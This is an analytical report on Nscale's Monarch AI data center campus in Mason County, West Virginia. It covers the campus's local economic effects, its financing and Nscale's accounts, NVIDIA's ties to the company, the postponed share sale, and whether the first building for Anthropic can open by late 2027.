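The state forecasts 645 permanent jobs for the first phase, but that figure depends on all three buildings opening. If staffing is proportional to the number of buildings, Anthropic's building alone would support about 215. In a county of about 25,000 people, 645 permanent jobs would be a real gain, but most of the 4,375 expected construction jobs will end when the campus is finished. Jenkins reported that Nscale was still hiring in September, when construction was about to start.

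Supporters also point to school funding. Meadows cites an estimate from the state treasurer's office that Monarch and Project Tamarack could together bring Mason County's school system about $90 million a year. That would be a large sum for a small county, but the estimate depends on favorable assumptions. If the county gets only 30% of the property tax, the two projects would have to pay at least $300 million a year, unless some school levies fall outside the formula. The state would have to value their servers at far more than the 5% of cost it applies to some technology businesses.

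Many of the objections are as much about how the state made its decisions as about pollution. *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked* (Schulz, 2026) contrasts the state's "red carpet" for developers with the communities' view. Johnson connects residents' worries to West Virginia's long history with companies that came to extract its resources. Some groups and local governments are asking for more oversight rather than a ban.

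These reports mostly feature officials, campaigners and close neighbors, so they are a poor guide to how opinion divides across the county. King told Ross in the spring that the campus was "not a done deal" and that enough local pressure could still improve it. Because county rules are not an option, the comment period on the air permit is one of the few formal chances residents have to press for tighter limits, more frequent catalyst tests or public monitoring of the exhaust.

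## Who pays for Monarch, and is the money in place?

Investors and lenders would pay to build Monarch, and Nscale would repay them out of what Anthropic and any later tenants pay for computing. Most of the money to build it is not in place. In early December 2026, Nscale still had to raise at least $30 billion for Anthropic's building, and it had put off the share sale that was supposed to make borrowing easier.

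### What the first phase would cost

The West Virginia governor's office puts the cost of the first phase, which consists of the three buildings and the 2-gigawatt gas plant, at $69.2 billion. That figure is so large that it must include the servers. It does not include the expansion to 8 gigawatts.

One building's share would be about $23 billion, but Nscale's own figure is higher. Dina reports that the Anthropic project alone needs at least $30 billion more. At that rate, three buildings would cost $90 billion.

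Nscale's figure looks more accurate. At The Information's estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, servers for 460 megawatts would cost at least $23 billion, which would use up the building's whole share of the state's total. EnergyTech's range for construction adds $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion, bringing the building's cost to between $28 billion and $32 billion, with servers making up 70% to 85%. The first building's price may also include costs shared with the other two, such as the gas connection, so tripling it could somewhat overstate the total for all three.

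### Nscale's accounts

Nscale earns very little compared with these sums. In the Form S-1 it filed on 18 September, it reported revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion for the first half of 2026. An amendment on 12 November added estimates for the first nine months, which EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) sets out. Subtracting one from the other gives the third quarter:

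| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | First nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $140.6 million | $166.9 million | $307.5 million |
| Net loss | $1,020 million | $672 million | $1,692 million |

The nine-month figures are preliminary, and Nscale's auditor, KPMG, has not reviewed them.

Nscale's revenue is growing fast, mainly because it switched on GPUs in Portugal and Norway during the first half. Third-quarter revenue exceeded that of the previous six months combined. One customer accounted for 52% of first-half revenue, down from 73% in 2025.

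About half of the nine-month loss, $854 million, arose outside Nscale's operations. The rise in Nscale's valuation is a more likely cause than interest, which can't explain much of that amount because the company owed only $137.4 million at the end of June. When a company has promised investors shares at a set price and the shares become more valuable, it may have to record the difference as a loss, even though no cash leaves the business.

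The operating loss, a better guide to how the business is doing, was $837.5 million for the nine months, up from $67.6 million a year earlier. Rijo puts the cost of providing Nscale's services in the first half at $189.6 million before depreciation, the yearly allowance for equipment such as chips losing value. That is $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Some of this is normal for a company opening new sites, since it pays for space, power and staff before customers' payments build up, but it leaves Nscale with no profits to put into Monarch.

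### What the contracts are worth

Nscale prefers to point to its total contract value, the sum customers may pay over the life of their contracts. On 7 August 2026, *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had $51 billion in contracted revenue it had yet to earn. Four weeks later, Nscale was telling investors that its contracts totaled $103 billion, according to *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Anthropic agreements account for $44.6 billion of the increase. The rest may come from other new business or from a different way of counting.

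At the end of August, the total was $103.4 billion. Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for $88.4 billion of it, or about 85%, and all other customers combined for the remaining $15 billion.

Microsoft's share of Nscale's contracts comes from other sites, since the Monarch letter was never a contract. Nscale already had $38 billion of contracts at the end of 2025, more than two months before it announced the letter, and its later Microsoft orders were for Narvik and Sines. Microsoft's payments will do little to fund Monarch, because Nscale needs them to pay for the machines in Norway, Portugal and Texas.

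By 12 November the total had reached $105.8 billion, but contracts worth only $6.4 billion were active, which presumably means that Nscale had begun to provide the service. It still had to build for the rest. The total is a maximum, because Nscale may deliver late or lose a customer before a site opens, as it did at Loughton.

### How a neocloud pays for a data center

A neocloud can raise money by selling shares. It never has to repay that money, but its existing owners are left with a smaller share of the company and any future profit.

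It can also issue convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, often at a discount to the price new investors pay. With a 20% discount, a $100 note would convert into $125 worth of shares when the company listed. If the company never lists, it may have to repay the note in cash. The notes Nscale agreed to sell NVIDIA are unsecured, so if Nscale failed, lenders with a claim on particular assets would be repaid first.

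Most of the money for GPUs normally comes from secured loans. A typical one works like this:

1. The neocloud sets up a subsidiary to own the GPUs and hold the customer's contract.
2. Lenders advance part of the GPUs' price as the machines arrive.
3. The customer pays the subsidiary, which covers its running costs and its loan payments before passing anything on to the parent company.
4. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the GPUs and rent them out or sell them.

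Lenders in these deals examine the customer closely, because a good contract holds its value while GPUs depreciate quickly. The change of tenant at Monarch from Microsoft to Anthropic therefore affects the financing. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, while Anthropic is a much younger company with very large computing bills. Lenders will probably charge more for a loan that depends on Anthropic's payments, or lend less.

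Nscale would also have to put in its own money, raised from shares or convertible notes. It would need $6 billion if lenders covered 80% of $30 billion, or $3 billion if they covered 90%.

### What Nscale has raised so far

| Date | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1.1 billion | shares |
| February 2026 | $1.4 billion | loan secured by GPUs |
| March 2026 | $2 billion | shares |
| September 2026 | $3.36 billion | convertible financing |

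Aker led the September 2025 round. According to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025), it put in $285 million in cash and land and got a 9.3% stake. If the whole stake came from that investment, Nscale was then worth about $3.1 billion. Six months later, the March round valued it at $14.6 billion. According to Sheldon, writing for Leverage Shares, the investors who joined Aker and 8090 Industries in March include the trading firms Citadel and Jane Street, as well as NVIDIA, Dell, Lenovo and Nokia, which all sell data center equipment.

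Third Point, an American hedge fund, led the September financing. Stanciuc reported on 25 September that the round had closed except for $1 billion from NVIDIA, which was due to close around 16 November.

Excluding the secured loan, Nscale agreed to raise about $6.5 billion in these rounds within a year. That is a lot for a company founded in 2024, but it is less than a quarter of the money needed for Anthropic's building, and Nscale has had other sites to pay for.

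On 30 September Nscale held $3.58 billion in cash and owed $5.52 billion. The convertible financing had closed only days earlier. Without it, Nscale would have had between $0.2 billion and $1.2 billion in cash, depending on whether the $3.36 billion includes NVIDIA's late payment. The financing probably also accounts for about half of the $5.4 billion rise in debt since June. The rest must be other borrowing, possibly including loans for GPUs at Narvik and elsewhere.

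None of this was set aside for Anthropic's building, which had no committed financing in September and still needed at least $30 billion in early December, according to 东方财富网. Nscale had previously expected its resources to last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need more funding in 2027.

Nscale has a deadline for securing the financing, because Anthropic may end the agreements if it fails. Lenders would therefore be relying mainly on a contract that Anthropic can leave if they don't lend enough. Banks often deal with this by signing all the loans at once and releasing the money in stages, but they would first want to see an air permit, a gas supply and a source for Nscale's own share of the cost.

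### Does Anthropic's price cover the building?

Anthropic's full price of about $7.4 billion a year comes to $16 million per megawatt. If the building's 146,000 GPUs are in constant use, that is the $5.80 per GPU-hour estimated earlier.

The building would cost at least $65 million per megawatt, so Anthropic's payments would take about four years to match the cost. Over the full six years, they would total $44.6 billion, which is $14.6 billion more than a $30 billion building cost. A lot of that difference would go to whoever supplied the $30 billion, so it would not all be profit.

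Suppose Nscale had to repay the whole amount, with a return, in six equal yearly payments. The amount left over from Anthropic's payments would depend heavily on the rate:

| Yearly return to lenders and investors | Yearly repayment | Left from Anthropic's payments |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $6.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 8% | $6.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 10% | $6.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 12% | $7.3 billion | $0.1 billion |

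The money left over has to cover the building's running costs, which include gas, staff, repairs, insurance and property tax. Gas alone could cost about $160 million a year at the price assumed earlier for the whole plant. At a 10% return, Nscale would have nothing left if late deliveries or outages caused it to collect 7% less than the maximum.

The calculation leaves out several things, some of which make the deal look worse and others better:

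- **Interest before opening.** Nscale has to buy engines and chips before Anthropic owes anything. If it borrowed the $30 billion six months early on average, a 10% rate would add $1.5 billion.
- **The building and power plant.** These should last much longer than six years. If they were still worth $5 billion at the end, Nscale could set aside about $650 million less each year at a 10% return.
- **The old chips.** If 146,000 GPUs could still earn $1 an hour each after the contract ended, they would bring in about $1.3 billion a year before costs.
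- **The cost itself.** If the state's figure is right and the building costs only $23 billion, Nscale would have about $2.1 billion left each year at a 10% return.

On these numbers the Anthropic deal can make money, but the profit depends on cheap financing and on what the site is worth after 2033. Nscale can't do much now about the site's later value, but it can affect the financing, so the loan terms matter almost as much as the price Anthropic agreed to pay.

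### NVIDIA's several roles

NVIDIA would sell Nscale the most expensive part of the campus, and it also owns part of Nscale. It bought shares in the September 2025 and March 2026 funding rounds. It also committed $2 billion to the September 2026 convertible financing, twice what Nscale had first disclosed, according to Dina's account of Bloomberg's report. If the $3.36 billion includes all of NVIDIA's money, other investors put in only about $1.4 billion. Nscale is creating a class of non-voting shares for NVIDIA alone, so NVIDIA can own more of the company without gaining more voting power.

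NVIDIA has also been a customer of some neoclouds. In 2025, it agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to anyone else. A similar agreement would make Monarch's two empty buildings much easier to finance, but Nscale has not announced one for the campus.

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular. NVIDIA gives a company money, the company spends it on NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA reports the sale as revenue, which can make demand for the chips look stronger than it is. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent did something similar in the late 1990s, when they lent customers the money to buy their equipment. Many of those customers went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and future sales.

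The usual defense is that suppliers often help finance big purchases. Caterpillar, for example, is lending money for Monarch's engines, and few people object. NVIDIA's $2 billion is also small next to the roughly $23 billion that servers for Anthropic's building would cost, so NVIDIA could not be paying for most of its own sales there. The rest of the money has to come from people who expect Anthropic to pay.

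That is a good answer for the first building, although NVIDIA has money in the tenant as well as the landlord. NVIDIA said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. But Anthropic has a large business of its own, and it has promised to pay Nscale several times that amount. The argument that the funding is circular is stronger for the other two buildings. If Nscale ordered chips for them before it had a tenant, NVIDIA's money could create demand for chips that nobody else had asked for.

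A less common but seemingly stronger objection is that NVIDIA's willingness to invest is weak evidence that Nscale is a sound business. An ordinary investor loses if Nscale fails, but NVIDIA could lose its entire $2 billion and still come out ahead if the investment led to enough chip sales. Third Point's investment is better evidence because Third Point doesn't sell chips.

Nscale depends on NVIDIA more than the reverse. In the November amendment, Nscale warned that NVIDIA does not have to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive on the day Nscale filed the amendment. According to a report by The Information that Dina cites, venture investors and founders expect NVIDIA to make fewer deals without him, and Nscale is one of the companies that would be affected.

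### The postponed share sale

Nscale has applied to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL, with Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley leading the sale. In August, SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Nscale hoped to raise $3 billion, possibly as soon as September. The filings leave the price and the number of shares blank.

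Nscale's plans for the listing became less clear in November. On 10 November, Reuters relayed the Telegraph's report of a possible delay but could not verify it (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Two days later Nscale filed its amendment, which suggested the sale was still moving forward. By 4 December, Chinese financial media were relaying a report that Nscale had postponed the listing until 2027 and was considering the first quarter, most likely March, though the date could still move earlier or later.

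Price seems to be a large part of the problem. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* cited reports of a $35 billion valuation. According to 东方财富网, managers had hoped for more than $30 billion, while investors suggested between $16 billion and $19 billion. Even the investors' range is above the March valuation of $14.6 billion. But shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which already run far more computing than Nscale, fell sharply in November, so investors could buy a stake in either company for less.

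The lower Nscale's valuation, the more of the company it has to sell to raise a given amount. At $35 billion, it could raise $3 billion by selling about 9%. At $17.5 billion, it would have to sell 17%, and raising the $6 billion in the earlier example would mean selling about a third.

A $3 billion share sale would cover only a tenth of what Anthropic's building needs, and Nscale has not reserved the proceeds for Monarch. It says they are for "general corporate purposes", including data center projects. The listing matters more for the borrowing it would make possible. Lenders are reassured when a company publishes regular accounts and can sell more shares if a project runs over budget, as a listed company can. Some or all of the convertible notes might also turn into shares, which would reduce Nscale's debt before it asked for new loans.

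Nscale could get a better price for its shares by waiting until March if investors regain their confidence in AI companies. But it would then have only about nine months to raise most of the $30 billion before the end of 2027, when Anthropic's capacity is due, and it has to order chips well before then. It could borrow privately in the meantime, probably at a higher interest rate. To save money, Justin Osofsky, its chief operating officer, has slowed hiring until the share sale is complete.

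## How far has building got, and can the first systems run in late 2027?

In September 2026, Nscale was still preparing the ground and had not started building the data centers. It could still have some machines running for Anthropic by the end of 2027, but it probably won't fill the first building by then. The power plant did not appear to have its air permit by early December, and several of Nscale's other projects have run late.

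### The site so far

In April, Daniel Shapiro, the head of Nscale's power division, said construction was "weeks away". He expected it to finish by the end of 2026 and the plant to produce about 2 gigawatts early in 2027 (Ross, 2026, *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027*). *AI data center aims for 2027 launch* (Hamilton, 2026) also gave 2027 as the opening year.

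Caterpillar's delivery schedule ruled out 2 gigawatts that early. The engines were to arrive from September 2026 through August 2027, so at an even pace only about 500 of the 864 would have reached the site by the end of March 2027. Shapiro may have given a date for the first power and a figure for the finished plant, which the report then combined.

Crews were moving earth by spring. In May, stormwater from the site flooded neighboring homes. WV MetroNews (2026) reported that the site manager, Jason Bechtle, told a television station the stormwater controls had passed a check the week before. After another flood in July, the state ordered repairs and stopped work in one drainage area. When Schulz visited that month, a bulldozer was working on an earth bank meant to prevent a third flood. No buildings had gone up. By then, 60% of homeowners in the adjoining neighborhood had agreed to sell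 to the developers.

Bechtle told Jenkins that by 20 September crews were still doing ground work but were close to starting on the buildings. In November, Nscale's *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia* described all 1.38 gigawatts of the first phase as "currently under construction". That is fair if construction includes ground work, but it does not mean that three data centers are going up.

Nscale was still hiring in September. Its web page forecasts more than 9,400 jobs a year across the state during construction, over twice the governor's figure of 4,375 construction jobs, but neither figure is a count of people on the site. The larger one probably includes work at suppliers and local businesses.

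The suppliers Shapiro named in April were mostly for the power plant. Besides Caterpillar, they were Babcock & Wilcox, known for boilers and pollution controls, and Powell Industries, which makes switchgear (equipment that connects and disconnects electrical circuits). Their executives visited the area that week.

### What is left to do

For Anthropic's building, the remaining work runs roughly in this order:

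1. The state issues the air permit. Because of the 30-day comment period, a final permit was unlikely before January.
2. Hope Gas finishes the pipeline, which it had planned to do by the end of 2026, and Nscale secures the gas to fill it.
3. Caterpillar delivers the engines, and crews connect them to the gas supply, radiators and switchgear.
4. Contractors put up the building.
5. They install the pipes, pumps and dry coolers and check them for leaks.
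6. Nscale brings in about 2,000 racks and connects them to power, water and the network.
7. Engineers test the engines, batteries, cooling and computers together, and Anthropic accepts the capacity in blocks.

Much of this can happen at the same time. Hope Gas can lay pipe while Caterpillar ships engines and contractors put up walls. Because the building has four wings, crews can install cooling in one while another still has no roof. The racks must come late because they need a clean, dry room with working power and cooling.

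The air permit is harder to work around. Federal rules generally stop a company from building the engines of a major pollution source before it has a permit, and the ban can extend to the engines' foundations. The Maryland Department of the Environment found that a data center developer had poured foundations for diesel generators before getting its final permit, and told the developer to stop all work connected with them.

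WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* reports that local officials issued two stop-work orders at a 300-megawatt project in New Jersey because they believed the developers had started installing a gas tank and fuel cells without approval. Mason County could not issue such orders at Monarch, but the state can stop work there, as it did in July.

Installing the chips should take less time than building the power plant. According to BeBeez, NVIDIA claims that the new racks' cable-free trays cut installation from two hours to five minutes. That will help when a tray needs replacing, but crews will still have to connect and test thousands of power cables, water hoses and fiber links.

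The opening date therefore most likely depends on the power plant. Cole says data centers in general are easy to build but "much harder and slower to power". To hand over one wing in December 2027, Nscale would need the wing's 72 engines in place by July, if running the engines and batteries together takes three months and installing and testing the computers then takes two. It would also need the air permit by early spring and gas by July. These durations are rough, but they leave little room for a long permit dispute or a late pipeline. The missing finance could also delay the chip order, even if the plant is ready.

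### Late 2027, mid-2028 and 2031

News reports often run together three targets that describe different things:

| Target date | What should be working | Main engines needed, with spares |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | first computers for the customer | 72 for one wing, 288 for Anthropic's building |
| First half of 2028 | about 2 GW of power generation | 864 |
| 2031 | about 8 GW of power generation | about 3,200 |

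The late-2027 target has stayed the same despite the change of customer. Nscale (2026) planned to make the first deliveries to Microsoft then. After Anthropic signed, Sævold (2026) still reported in *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* that the campus would operate from the end of 2027. Nscale could meet this target with a single block of machines.

The 2028 target is for the power plant, according to CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject*. In June, Nscale also said on its campus page that it aimed to deliver all 1.35 gigawatts of computing by early 2028. By November the page no longer gave a delivery date. Dropping it was sensible, since two of the three buildings had no signed customer.

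The number of engines Nscale must install each month depends on when it can start:

| Installation starts | Monthly rate to finish Anthropic's 288 by the end of 2027 | Monthly rate to finish all 864 by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 24 | 48 |
| April 2027 | 32 | 58 |
| July 2027 | 48 | 72 |

Even 48 engines a month means finishing more than two every working day for a year and a half. The rates for Anthropic's building are minimums, because Nscale needs time to test the computers after the engines are running.

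Engine deliveries should not cause a delay if Caterpillar keeps to its schedule. At an even pace, 288 engines would have arrived by the end of December 2026, enough for Anthropic's whole building. Some may have to be stored until the permit is issued.

Nscale has little reason to rush the rest. Anthropic's building needs only a third of the engines, and the others would sit idle without more computers. Unless Nscale signs customers for the other two buildings early in 2027, it will probably miss the mid-2028 target, though that would do little harm.

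The 2031 target is much less certain. To meet it, Nscale would have to install about 56 engines a month for three and a half years after mid-2028. When Ross interviewed him in April, Shapiro had no timeline for starting the second phase.

### Nscale's record

The delay at Glomfjord, in northern Norway, is probably the most useful warning. Nscale is developing the site for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. By mid-October it was six months behind schedule because of cooling leaks, local regulations and construction delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips*. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) also cites a transformer fire.

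The leaks are relevant to West Virginia because Monarch's racks would depend entirely on liquid cooling, but the local rules in Norway are not. Glomfjord is also much smaller than Anthropic's building, which would have 460 megawatts. In a 2025 company profile, Nscale gave the capacity of its original Norwegian data center as 30 megawatts, expandable to 60.

A six-month delay at Monarch would move the first computers to mid-2028 and postpone up to $3.7 billion of Anthropic's payments. Nscale's customer contracts include penalties for lateness, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic could end part of its agreement if Nscale missed a stated deadline.

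Nscale's Narvik project has also been delayed. When OpenAI was still the planned customer, the target was 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Sacra's *Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility*. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that the first data center in Narvik would be ready in 2027. The change of customer may explain some of that delay. Microsoft withdrew from the Loughton project after several delays, according to Røise (2026) in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*.

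Nscale has done better in Portugal. Microsoft's first GPUs at Sines were due from the first quarter of 2026, and Nscale switched on machines there in the first half of the year. But another company, Start Campus, developed the site. Sines is therefore good evidence that Nscale can install and run GPUs, but much weaker evidence that it can build a data center and a power plant from scratch.

Nscale also has to install GPUs much faster. On 31 August, about 25,000 (5%) of the 461,000 GPUs in its active and signed contracts were in service. By mid-November that number had roughly doubled, an increase of about 10,000 a month. At that rate, filling one of Monarch's wings would take three or four months, and filling Anthropic's whole building would take 14 months.

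Nscale has not handled an order of this size before. ByteDance, its biggest customer in 2025, rented 2,304 NVIDIA chips in Norway, according to a Financial Times report cited in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's building would hold about 64 times as many. Nscale also has Rubin GPUs due at Narvik in 2027 and at Sines from late that year, so Monarch may compete with those sites for chips and experienced staff.

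### How quickly others have built

Two large American AI sites that use on-site gas power show that Monarch's opening date is possible:

| Site | Work began | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas: first two buildings, over 200 MW | June 2024 | power in the first half of 2025 | first racks arrived in June 2025, and the buildings were running by the end of September |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | March 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse | 1.5 GW in April 2026 | about 946 MW of computing equipment in September 2026 |

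At Abilene, the developer Crusoe had both buildings running about 15 months after construction began. Monarch has about 20 months between the start of ground work in spring 2026 and the end of 2027. But Anthropic's building alone needs more than twice as much power as the two Abilene buildings combined, and Nscale spent at least five of its 20 months on ground work. Abilene also had a connection to the public grid, so it did not depend entirely on its gas turbines.

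Colossus 2 is a closer comparison to Monarch because xAI relied heavily on its own gas turbines. It grew very quickly, reaching about twice the capacity of Anthropic's building in 18 months, but it still seems to have missed the 1.5-gigawatt target that Elon Musk set in January 2026. Epoch AI's September estimate comes to only about 1.2 gigawatts, even after adding 30% for cooling and losses.

xAI had two advantages that Nscale lacks. It started with an existing warehouse, and it ran turbines before getting air permits, arguing that temporary units did not need them. That argument, which environmental groups disputed, would not help Nscale because Monarch's engines are permanent.

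### Are Nscale's reasons for confidence good ones?

The best reason to expect the first systems in late 2027 is that Monarch doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Judging by the delay at Loughton, avoiding that wait could save years. Data Center Frontier argues that developers who control their own power supply increasingly have an advantage over those who depend on a utility. Marcellus Drilling News' *$12B Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* (2026) reports that Project Tamarack, also in Mason County, will use the grid. Comparing the two opening dates should eventually show how much time Nscale saved.

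The drawback is that even Monarch's first wing can't do useful work until its private power system is stable. A site with a grid connection can start its computers while engineers are still testing and fixing the generators.

The plant's 12 identical groups of engines should also help. Nscale can open one wing without finishing the other 11, which makes a partial opening in late 2027 much more realistic than it would be with one large power station. Crews should get faster as they repeat the work, though this will help less with the first wing, where they will meet most problems for the first time. Repetition won't speed up the air permit or the pipeline that all the groups share. A design fault could also appear in every group, so if Nscale installed hundreds of engines before testing the first group thoroughly, it might have to make the same repair hundreds of times.
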